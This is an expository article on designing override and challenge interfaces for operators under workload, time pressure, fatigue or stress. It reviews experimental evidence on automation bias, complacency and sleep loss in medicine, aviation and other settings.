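# Designing override and challenge interfaces for operators who are stressed, tired or distracted

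## What an override is and what the operator must do to make one

An override is an action a person takes to reject, stop or replace what an automated system advises or does. A nurse overrides prescribing software by entering a different dose from the one it recommends, a factory technician overrides a robot by pressing its stop button, and a pilot overrides the autopilot by switching it off and flying the aircraft. The person in each case is called the operator. Operators often have to override a system in the middle of another task, late in a night shift or during an emergency.

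In a challenge, the operator questions the system's advice and checks it against other evidence, then either accepts the advice or overrides it. Looking up independent data for that check is called verification. An operator can also override without a challenge, as when a technician sees a robot arm swing towards a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex.

An override is a form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system by monitoring it and intervening when necessary. An override is a fast intervention on a single output or a running process, unlike slower interventions such as retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. The person who makes the override is often the system's user. For example, a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool also corrects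 its mistakes.

### Three acts that share the name

People use the word "override" for three acts that ask quite different things of the operator.

| Act | Situation beforehand | If the operator does nothing | What the override takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | The system has proposed an answer, such as a dose | Usually the proposal waits for someone to accept it | A reason to doubt the answer, and a better answer |
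| Dismissing a warning | The operator has chosen a course and a warning has appeared | The operator's own plan waits | Often one click, sometimes with a typed reason |
| Stopping a machine | The system is already acting | The machine carries on | Reaching the control in time, and coping with the halt |

The kind of override an operator needs depends on the setting. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a factory robot may need a stop button, while the person in charge of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output.

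Distinguishing between these acts resolves an apparent contradiction. Clinicians dismiss most of the drug warnings on their screens, which looks like distrust of automation, yet people also often follow automated advice that is wrong, which looks like too much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1992) in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots with the automated checklist did so, compared with a quarter of those with a traditional one.

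The two findings concern different acts, but in both the operator chooses the option that needs less checking and lets work resume. A doctor who dismisses a warning can go ahead with a plan already made, and a pilot who accepts a recommendation does not have to come up with a plan. General trust in automation may have little to do with either choice.

Some people do distrust automated systems. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system err then reject its advice even where it outperforms them. A count of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight unless someone also knows which outputs were wrong.

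### The five steps of an intervention

To override well, an operator has to notice that something may be wrong, verify it, decide what to do, act, and then recover, which means doing or restarting whatever the system had been doing. The first four steps resemble those in two existing frameworks. In *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, Whaley, Xing and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on cognition for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and identified five functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar sequence for AI: monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene. Neither framework makes recovery a separate step, though Gaube and colleagues draw their sequence as a loop, in which an intervention changes the situation and monitoring starts again. The omission matters because an operator who has rejected the system's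 dose still has to come up with one.

For example, a nurse at 4 a.m. might be checking a recommended dose of 400 mg. The ward gives this drug at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The software has used a weight of 80 kg from an old record, but the patient now weighs 58 kg, so the right dose is 290 mg.

Noticing depends on attention, the selection of some information for processing at the expense of the rest. Nothing on the screen flashes, so the nurse has to look at the dose and find it odd for such a small patient. IDHEAS-G, the NRC's general method for analysing human error, treats detection as an active search in which people start with some idea of what they are looking for. An operator who expects the dose to be right has little to search for. Noticing also takes vigilance, which is sustained attention through long stretches in which nothing happens.

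Verification depends on working memory, which holds and manipulates a small amount of information for a few seconds. The nurse opens another screen, reads 58, and has to remember it along with the 5 and the 400 while returning to the first screen and multiplying. If a colleague interrupts to ask for the keys to the drug cupboard, the nurse may forget the 58 or, worse, return to the screen believing that the check is complete. The NRC puts the capacity of working memory at roughly seven to eleven items, which is at the high end of estimates in psychology, and adds that its contents decay with time and that other tasks interfere with them.

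Cognitive load is the demand that a task puts on attention and working memory at a given moment. Here it comes from three figures, a multiplication and a question about keys. A screen that showed the current weight next to the dose would lower the load without any change in the nurse. The NRC likewise says that control room displays reduce the load on working memory when they plot trends and add to it when they scatter the readings.

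Deciding again uses working memory, this time to compare the options, and draws on knowledge of the drug and the patient. It also depends on how much evidence the operator wants before intervening. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they warrant action. They note that the negative consequences people expect from an error or an intervention affect how they interpret the cues. A nurse who expects a sharp reply from the doctor on call will probably want more evidence than one who does not.

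If the control is obvious and familiar, the operator needs only enough attention to pick it and a hand movement to use it. A control three menus deep also takes working memory. Recovery then makes several demands at once. The nurse must work out the 290 mg dose, get a prescriber to authorise it, have the old weight corrected so that the next dose is not wrong too, and remember what the colleague interrupted. The nurse may also need skills that have faded while the software did the arithmetic.

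In the NRC's model, a task fails if any function it requires fails. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole intervention would succeed about 77% of the time. In the same model, exceeding the limits of attention or memory makes an error more likely but not certain, so an operator can use a bad interface many times before it contributes to an accident.

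### Workload, distraction, time pressure, fatigue and acute stress

People tend to call all five of these "pressure" or "stress", both in accident reports and in everyday speech. But the five have different effects, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

Workload is the amount of work an operator has to do in a given period, so caring for nine patients instead of five raises it. Distraction is anything that pulls attention away from the task. An interruption, like the question about the keys, is a distraction that makes the operator stop the task and resume it later. Time pressure occurs when the operator has, or seems to have, less time than the task needs. Fatigue is a lowered capacity to perform, caused by lost sleep, long hours or the time of night. Acute stress is the body and mind's immediate response to a threat, as when the patient's blood pressure collapses.

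The first three come from the situation, and a designer or manager can often reduce them directly, for example by silencing a needless alarm or moving a deadline. Fatigue and acute stress are states of the person that no screen can remove during the shift, so the design has to work despite them.

Existing schemes classify these conditions differently. The NRC lists mental fatigue, task complexity, and multitasking with interruptions and distractions as separate factors, but it combines time pressure and stress. Its staff made multitasking a separate factor because analysts had been classifying it as stress or complexity, which have very different effects on error. The same argument seems to apply to time pressure and stress, since a pharmacist with a long queue can be short of time but calm, and a control-room operator can be frightened even with an hour to act.

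### Automation bias and complacency

Accepting a wrong recommendation is usually called automation bias, which means using a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as the pilots who shut down the healthy engine did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert has sounded, although the altimeter shows the drift. Complacency is a pattern of checking an automated system less often or less fully than its known error rate calls for. The definition includes the error rate because nobody can check everything, and someone who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be using the time well.

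Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks has limited attention, and a system that has been right many times seems to need little of it, so the operator attends to the manual tasks instead. As long as nothing goes wrong, each unchecked output makes the next check seem less necessary, a process they call "learned carelessness". When the system does err, the operator has not looked at the contrary evidence, or has looked without taking it in.

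In their model, the strength of this bias depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. For example, it tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the operator's own analysis.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite work in which people who had met system errors in training became better at spotting them later. Both positions can be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it, but the interface would still need to do much to counter the bias that remains.

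Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram with computer support. Competition for attention explains the bias well in a busy cockpit, but less obviously when no second task draws attention away. People with only one task may be saving effort, or they may trust the system more than it deserves.

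Jovchevski and colleagues think both happen, and they divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In weak bias, the operator follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that was within reach. In strong bias, the operator knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. The nurse who never opens the weight chart shows weak bias. A nurse who reads 58 kg, calculates 290 mg and gives 400 mg because the software is usually right shows strong bias. Better access to the weight would help the first nurse but do little for the second.

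Their main example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own independent assessment with the AI's. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. This shows that experts do sometimes abandon correct judgements, but 38 to 29 is close to an even split, so it is weak evidence that they would have done better by always keeping their own assessment.

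Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when reliance goes beyond what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the operator feels. They are answering the objection that these people were unsure of themselves and reasonably deferred to a system that had served them well. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but still accepts its assessment of an applicant with an irregular income. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The argument is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason for doubt, but less so for the pathologists, since one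 bad outcome does not show that they trusted the system too much.

Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person with the right expertise could recognise the conflict "with optimal cognitive effort", and they exclude evidence that poor design or workload makes unreasonably hard to obtain. By that standard, a nurse who accepts 400 mg because checking the patient's weight takes three log-ins shows no automation bias. Few nurses can manage optimal effort at 4 a.m. The definition suits its purpose of judging moral fault, but a designer has to prevent the wrong dose whether or not the error counts as automation bias.

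### Conditions for effective oversight

An operator needs more than attention to the evidence. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues, including Langer, define these conditions most fully.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. Causal power means being able to change the outcome. The European Union's AI Act addresses this second condition by requiring that a person be able to intervene in a high-risk system, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that nobody in the workplace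 acts on. By their definition, a button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if an unattractive one, but an operator who fears the consequences of a false alarm may act as if it were unavailable.

Self-control means the operator can choose any of the available courses and carry it through. Severe sleep deprivation can take it away, as can a job uneventful enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Fitting intentions means the operator wants to reduce the risk. Ordinary workplace rules can undermine this without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not justify rejecting it.

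The conditions also help to distinguish the states that strain an operator. On this analysis, exhaustion weakens self-control and epistemic access. Time pressure mostly weakens epistemic access, but in extreme cases it also weakens causal power, because the operator may be unable to use an override that is available for only a split second.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a hospital cannot fairly hold an exhausted nurse responsible for a wrong dose if it left the patient's weight hidden and the control hard to find. Gaube and colleagues see such arrangements as an illusion of human control, because the operator is held responsible but lacks the means to prevent the harm.

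## How workload, distraction and time pressure affect whether wrong advice is overridden

Experiments only partly support the claim that busy operators accept more wrong advice than operators with time to spare. Reviews often repeat this claim, which would follow if automation bias came from limited attention. For example, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, restate the conclusion of earlier reviews that workload and time pressure both increase the bias. In experiments, competing tasks make people worse at catching what an automated monitor misses. But complicated cases and interruptions made no detectable difference in a large prescribing experiment, and studies of time pressure seem to contradict one another.

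### Competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence that busy people check less. Its two experiments tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In the multitasking version, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol centred in a window and switched pumps to keep fuel tanks at a set level. At the same time, an automated system monitored four gauges, and participants had to catch any malfunction it missed.

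*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account of the multitasking experiment, reports that 16 malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the monitor detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer moved off centre, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. For half of the 24 participants, the monitor's detection rate stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

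After the fourth block, people whose monitor kept changing in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose monitor had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap persisted for the rest of the two hours. It made no difference whether the constant monitor missed two malfunctions per block or seven, even though people with the worse monitor had plenty of evidence that it missed nearly half of them. When the monitor stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a constant monitor improved but never caught up with the other group.

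When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the automated gauges to supervise, the participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the monitor's reliability changed. This is good evidence that competing tasks reduce checking. However, the experimenters had told the busy participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so they may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Their errors were also omission errors, and someone who receives an explicit wrong recommendation might behave differently.

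The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which the computer took over the joystick task to lighten the workload. People watching the gauges without any aid became more accurate, but the benefit faded with practice. Relief from other work may therefore help newcomers more than experienced operators.

### Complicated cases and interruptions

An operator can also be busy because a single task is difficult. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one prescription that was dangerous for that patient. The software flagged the dangerous prescription in a third of the cases, missed it and flagged a safe medicine in another third, and did no checking in the rest.

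The researchers also varied the difficulty. A simple case had six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and a complex one had 17, including eight medicines. In some simple cases, a new task interrupted the student while they were reading about a drug. They had to find three pieces of information and calculate a dose before continuing.

| Type of case | Missed the danger, no software checks | Missed the danger, correct alerts | Missed the danger, faulty alerts | Left out a safe medicine after a false alert |
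|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 8% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% | 59% |
| Complex | 48% | 9% | 75% | 64% |

Overall, students missed the danger in 49% of cases without software checks and in 78% with faulty alerts. They also left out a safe medicine in 64% of cases when a false alert flagged it, compared with 7% without software checks. The researchers had told them to check the alerts against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

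Neither complexity nor interruptions made these errors significantly more common. The largest difference with interruptions was that fewer students obeyed the false alert after one, but this could have been chance. The complex cases may not have been hard enough to reveal an effect, since students missed about as many dangers in simple cases as in complex ones even when they had no software to rely on. The interruption was also just a single calculation, and a nurse interrupted several times by colleagues during one check might well do worse.

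Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined the students' cognitive load in a companion paper, *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2018). Complex cases raised the load, but students who made omission errors had a lower load than those who found the error. One would expect the opposite if overload caused the errors.

A likely explanation is that checking takes effort. A student who opens the drug reference has to compare doses, interactions and allergies, while one who relies on the software not raising an alert does not. Workload therefore depends on how much the operator chooses to do as well as on what the task demands. This makes it hard to use workload as a warning sign on a ward or in a control room, because a low reading could mean either that the shift is easy or that nobody is checking.

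### Time pressure

The experiment described earlier, in which pathology experts sometimes replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one, also tested time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model, very accurate on about half of the images but with substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing of a tissue sample.

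Experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If the estimates are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a true increase from 7% to 11%.

The wrong estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. This is weak evidence, because they did not test the difference statistically. The errors also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points, so a gap of eight points between two groups of 19 could well be chance.

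There is better evidence that time pressure changed how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate. Researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist might first estimate 40%, receive an AI estimate of 70%, and settle on 55%. The weight of advice is then (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15/30 = 0.5, meaning the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it completely, negative if they move away from it, and above 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined if the advice equals the initial estimate.

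To avoid values outside the range from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised variant:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The pathologist in the example scores 0.5 on this variant too. But a pathologist who lowered their estimate from 40% to 30% after seeing the AI's 70% would have a weight of advice of −0.33 and a normalised score of 0.2, so the variant counts a move away from the AI as slight reliance on it. Estimates would also have moved somewhat without any AI, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

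On the normalised variant, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The increase is statistically significant but small in practice. When the AI and the expert differ by 30 points, the extra 0.06 moves the final estimate by slightly less than two points.

It can also be sensible to rely more on advice when short of time. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them gives the advice this weight:

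best weight = (own typical error)² / ((own typical error)² + (advice's typical error)²)

Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 points with it. If the AI's typical error equalled that of an unhurried expert, the best weight to give the AI's estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 under the countdown, almost exactly the increase that occurred. Experts with the AI's help and a ten-second countdown were, on average, slightly more accurate than experts with neither. The increase in reliance alone therefore does not show that time pressure made the experts' judgement worse. The concern is that experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although less strongly.

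The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it is not the chance that an expert follows wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which compared accuracy on images with correct and incorrect suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI.

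Dratsch and colleagues' result shows how strong the effect of wrong advice can be even without added pressure, since they did not set out to test workload. Sánchez (2026), in a review of AI in clinical reasoning titled *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis that needs further testing. Sánchez also reports a randomised Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. A tool can therefore improve overall results and still mislead its users when it is wrong.

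Experiments outside medicine seem to conflict on the effects of time pressure. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People who were short of time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. This suggests that they were not choosing carefully when to depend on it.

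Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. However, the main results concern accuracy, which the shorter limit never improved, even with a highly reliable aid. Participants may have ignored good advice, or they may have combined it badly with a hasty search of their own. The study conflicts more clearly with Rice and colleagues on whether time pressure can improve performance than on whether it increases reliance.

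A later luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), measured how people searched by having 45 novices uncover each image bit by bit with a mouse, in either five or ten seconds. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its advice first. The five-second group was worse at detecting weapons and, when a bag contained none, uncovered less of the image before deciding. Time pressure thus reduced the evidence people gathered for themselves, whether or not it changed their opinion of the aid.

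People can also use an aid more without deferring to it more. Boussemart (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, reports that people planning simulated military strikes used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they approached the problem.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in how hard the advice was to verify. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that when automation bias appeared in people with only one task, the task was typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. This evidence is limited because few of the 40 studies they reviewed tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it.

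Checking one of the gauges in the flight simulation took only a glance, which people with nothing else to do made but people also using a joystick often didn't. Verifying a prescription takes reading and comparison, and the medical students often failed to do it properly even in simple cases. Extra work may therefore interfere with checking most when a check is easy enough for an unhurried operator but takes too much effort for a busy one. When a check takes a lot of effort, operators may skip it whether they are busy or not. This explanation fits the results, but they come from different tasks and different people. A proper test would vary the workload and the effort of checking in the same experiment.

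The 1992 flight-simulation report weakly suggests the same pattern. When the computer took over one task, participants noticed about 50% of its small errors in tracking but only 25% of those in fuel management, which was more complex. The measure was rough because it relied on participants' own reports, which the experimenters asked for after only some of the blocks.

The operator's spare capacity also matters, but operators who have it may not use it. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that demanding conditions leave people less capacity for deciding whether to rely on an aid, so they decide intuitively. That would explain the greater dependence under time pressure in the drone task, but not why the medical students who missed errors had a lower cognitive load. Those students may have had spare capacity but seen no reason to use it for checking. Sánchez,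 who searched the literature up to August 2026, points out that the studies in the review did not directly test whether AI support helps most when it adds nothing to the clinician's load.

Driving experiments suggest that a sudden change in workload may itself cause problems. Wagner (2023), in *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, gave people a visual pattern to remember during a simulated drive and questioned them about it afterwards. While driving, they had to decide whether and when to switch off the automation, in one experiment because of an ambiguous road hazard and in another because the automation had failed. In both, rapid changes between low and high load affected how accurately people took over. The effect also depended on the level of load and on how far through the experiment they were, so the results do not support a simple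 rule that more load means fewer interventions.

Wagner also describes a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2012) in which some drivers played twenty questions. When a critical incident occurred during the game, drivers using automation slowed down less effectively than those driving manually. Wagner reports the researchers' explanation that a manageable workload suddenly became too high because these drivers had to deal with the incident and take back control at the same time. Average workload over a whole shift or journey would hide such a jump.

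The severity of the time limit may partly explain the contrast between the drone and luggage experiments. Rieger and colleagues describe the time pressure in the experiments by Rice's group as extreme. People with hardly any time to look have little information besides the aid's advice. If they have 4.5 seconds, they can make a partial search and may then trust their own result over better advice. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) report that people with enough time tended to ignore even a highly reliable aid, and so did worse than the aid alone. Time pressure reduced these mistaken overrides, but it helped less when the targets were easy to find. This fits the formula for the best weight, since advice helps people less when their own judgement is good.

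Advice may also have a different effect if it arrives before the operator has formed a view. In Rieger and Manzey's first experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before inspecting the luggage, and the shorter time limit reduced accuracy with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working without an aid. People who have already looked can compare the advice with what they saw, while those who see the advice first may end their search early. The two orders were tried in separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Across the experiments, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have, so even those who looked first probably rejected some good advice.

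## How fatigue, sleep loss and sudden stress affect intervention

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) found that people who had been awake all night followed a wrong diagnosis less often than rested people and checked advice more, even though checking takes effort. Sleep loss seems instead to make people slow to abandon a course of action that has stopped working, and to make them miss signals that look unimportant. Sudden stress mostly slows thinking, for a period of seconds to about a minute.

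### One night without sleep

In the Berlin experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support plant that automatically kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When something broke, such as a valve that began to leak, an alarm came on. The participant then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair took. As side tasks, participants recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon as soon as it appeared.

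An automated aid diagnosed the faults. Half of the participants then had to carry out the necessary steps themselves, while for the other half the aid carried them all out once the participant had confirmed. To check a diagnosis, participants had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

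Everyone worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another, a week apart, from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid switched off in the first and last. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the participants did the night session first, so they saw this error by day, while the others saw it at night.

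| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 people | 1 of 16 people |
| Share of the needed data checked before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |

During the day, the seven people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of only 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had looked at all of them. The seven had also been checking less and less as the session went on, as one would expect from learned carelessness.

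The night workers' care came with slower responses to the icon and higher ratings of effort. When they returned to manual work in the last block, people whose aid had been carrying out the repairs also had more trouble at night than by day, while people whose aid had only named the cause did not. Yet while the aid was running, the more automated version had protected better against sleepiness, because its users found faults as quickly at night as by day from the start. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the evidence on checking. The statistical test only just reached the usual threshold for the time taken to find faults, and missed it for the time that oxygen spent out of range.

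The main result is also fragile, because it rests on one wrong diagnosis per person and a difference of six people. If the time of day made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this unlikely would be about 0.04 by an exact test. If one more person had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the probability would have been about 0.11. The two groups also differed in experience, since those who met the error at night had learned to use the aid by day, and vice versa.

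The participants were students with only two light side tasks and a fault about every seven minutes. The researchers had just warned them to check, and suggest that they may have checked partly to keep themselves awake. If so, the benefit would probably disappear on a ward where a tired nurse already has too much to do.

### Protecting the main task

The Berlin researchers explain their results with the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997. In this model, tired or stressed people work harder to protect their most important goals and let lesser ones slip. An operator can therefore do the main task as well as ever while putting in more effort, using simpler methods and slowing down on side tasks, so performance on the main task alone would not reveal the fatigue.

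The model predicts that tired operators will keep checking the system's advice if they treat checking as part of the main task, but will drop it first if they treat it as an optional extra. In earlier work, also with people who had lost a night's sleep, Hockey and colleagues (1998) found that participants gathered information in less demanding ways. The explicit warning in the Berlin study may have led participants to treat checking as part of the main task rather than as an extra. If so, whether a nurse at 4 a.m. checks a suggested dose depends a good deal on whether the ward treats verifying the patient's weight as part of the job or as a formality.

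In a NASA-funded experiment, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues separated the effect of time of day from that of sleep loss. They tested people at 5 a.m., near the low point of the body clock, or at 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up overnight, although the 5 a.m. group had probably still slept less than usual. In one part, 49 people ran the same simulated plant as in Berlin, with an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis.

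The 5 a.m. group was again more active. They checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before the aid's first error, and they took more diagnostic steps when its advice was wrong than when it was correct, while the 5 p.m. group took the same number for both. The 5 a.m. group's extra checking did not improve their diagnoses. Across both groups, the share of correct repair orders fell from 89% with good advice to 17% with bad advice, and Clegg and colleagues found no difference between morning and afternoon.

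Training may explain why checking helped in the Berlin study but not in the NASA one. The Berlin students had a four-hour practice session and passed a 45-minute test before the experiment, whereas the NASA participants had about an hour's instruction on the plant. Tired operators who check readings diligently still benefit only if they understand what the readings mean.

In the other part of the NASA experiment, 47 people did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio messages and watching for changes in lights and gauges. They did almost everything as well in the early morning as in the afternoon, but they detected a red warning light only 64% of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m. This drop appeared only when the tracking task was at its hardest. Compensatory control predicts a loss in this kind of monitoring, because people in earlier research had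 rated it as boring and unimportant. Clegg and colleagues compared many measures and found a clear deficit in only one, so the size of the drop needs confirming.

Monitoring an automated system that seems to be working is often boring and low-priority, so an operator can be careful about the advice in front of them and still miss a signal that nobody has pointed out. Both versions of the plant simulation removed this danger because an alarm alerted participants when they needed to start looking.

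Clegg and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Wickens and others (2015), which found that sleep deprivation impaired performance about three times as much during the body clock's night as during its day. A single early start and a whole night awake are therefore very different loads, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

### Changing course after losing sleep

When the evidence contradicts a system, the operator has to give up the plan that depended on it. Sleep loss seems to impair this more than it impairs checking by a known procedure. Harrison and Horne concluded in their research review, *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), that short-term sleep deprivation leaves performance intact on complex tasks that follow rules and have one logical answer, because people find such tasks interesting and make an extra effort. Despite that effort,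 sleep loss impairs decisions that require people to deal with the unexpected, think of new ideas, revise plans, handle competing distractions or communicate effectively.

Verifying a diagnosis in the Berlin plant was a rule-based task of this sort, since each fault had a fixed set of readings to inspect. *Feedback Blunting* (2015), a Washington State University experiment, tested something closer to revising a plan. In it, 26 people lived in a laboratory for six days, and 13 of them, chosen at random, went 62 hours without sleep. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each one or hold back. They had to learn from the outcomes which numbers earned pretend money when they responded and which lost it. The researchers then reversed the values without telling them.

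*Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's account by Ferguson, reports that rested people adapted within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group had almost no success even after 40. The sleep-deprived group also had smaller skin conductance responses to the outcomes, which indicates a weaker emotional reaction to being right or wrong. Their scanning of working memory was not significantly worse. Their attention lapsed more often, but the lapses could not account for the failure to adapt. The researchers propose that a sleep-deprived person may register an error without it having its usual effect on the next choice.

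Difficulty changing a learned response would be a serious problem for someone supervising a system that goes wrong partway through a shift. Suppose software has given good insulin doses all night, and then a glucose sensor begins to read high. The nurse has learned that accepting the dose works. To change course, the nurse has to give a few bad outcomes more weight than a long run of good ones, much as the reversed numbers required.

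The two studies are only partly comparable. Participants in *Feedback Blunting* had been awake about three times as long as the Berlin students, had to answer almost instantly, and received no automated advice. Ferguson quotes one of the researchers as saying that a sleep-deprived brain cannot process feedback. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, and none of the participants were merely tired after a single night shift.

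A nap may restore reaction speed before it restores judgement. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still responded too early or failed to hold back more often. Performance recovered fully after a night with eight hours in bed. An operator back from a short nap could therefore react quickly but still have trouble stopping a wrong click.

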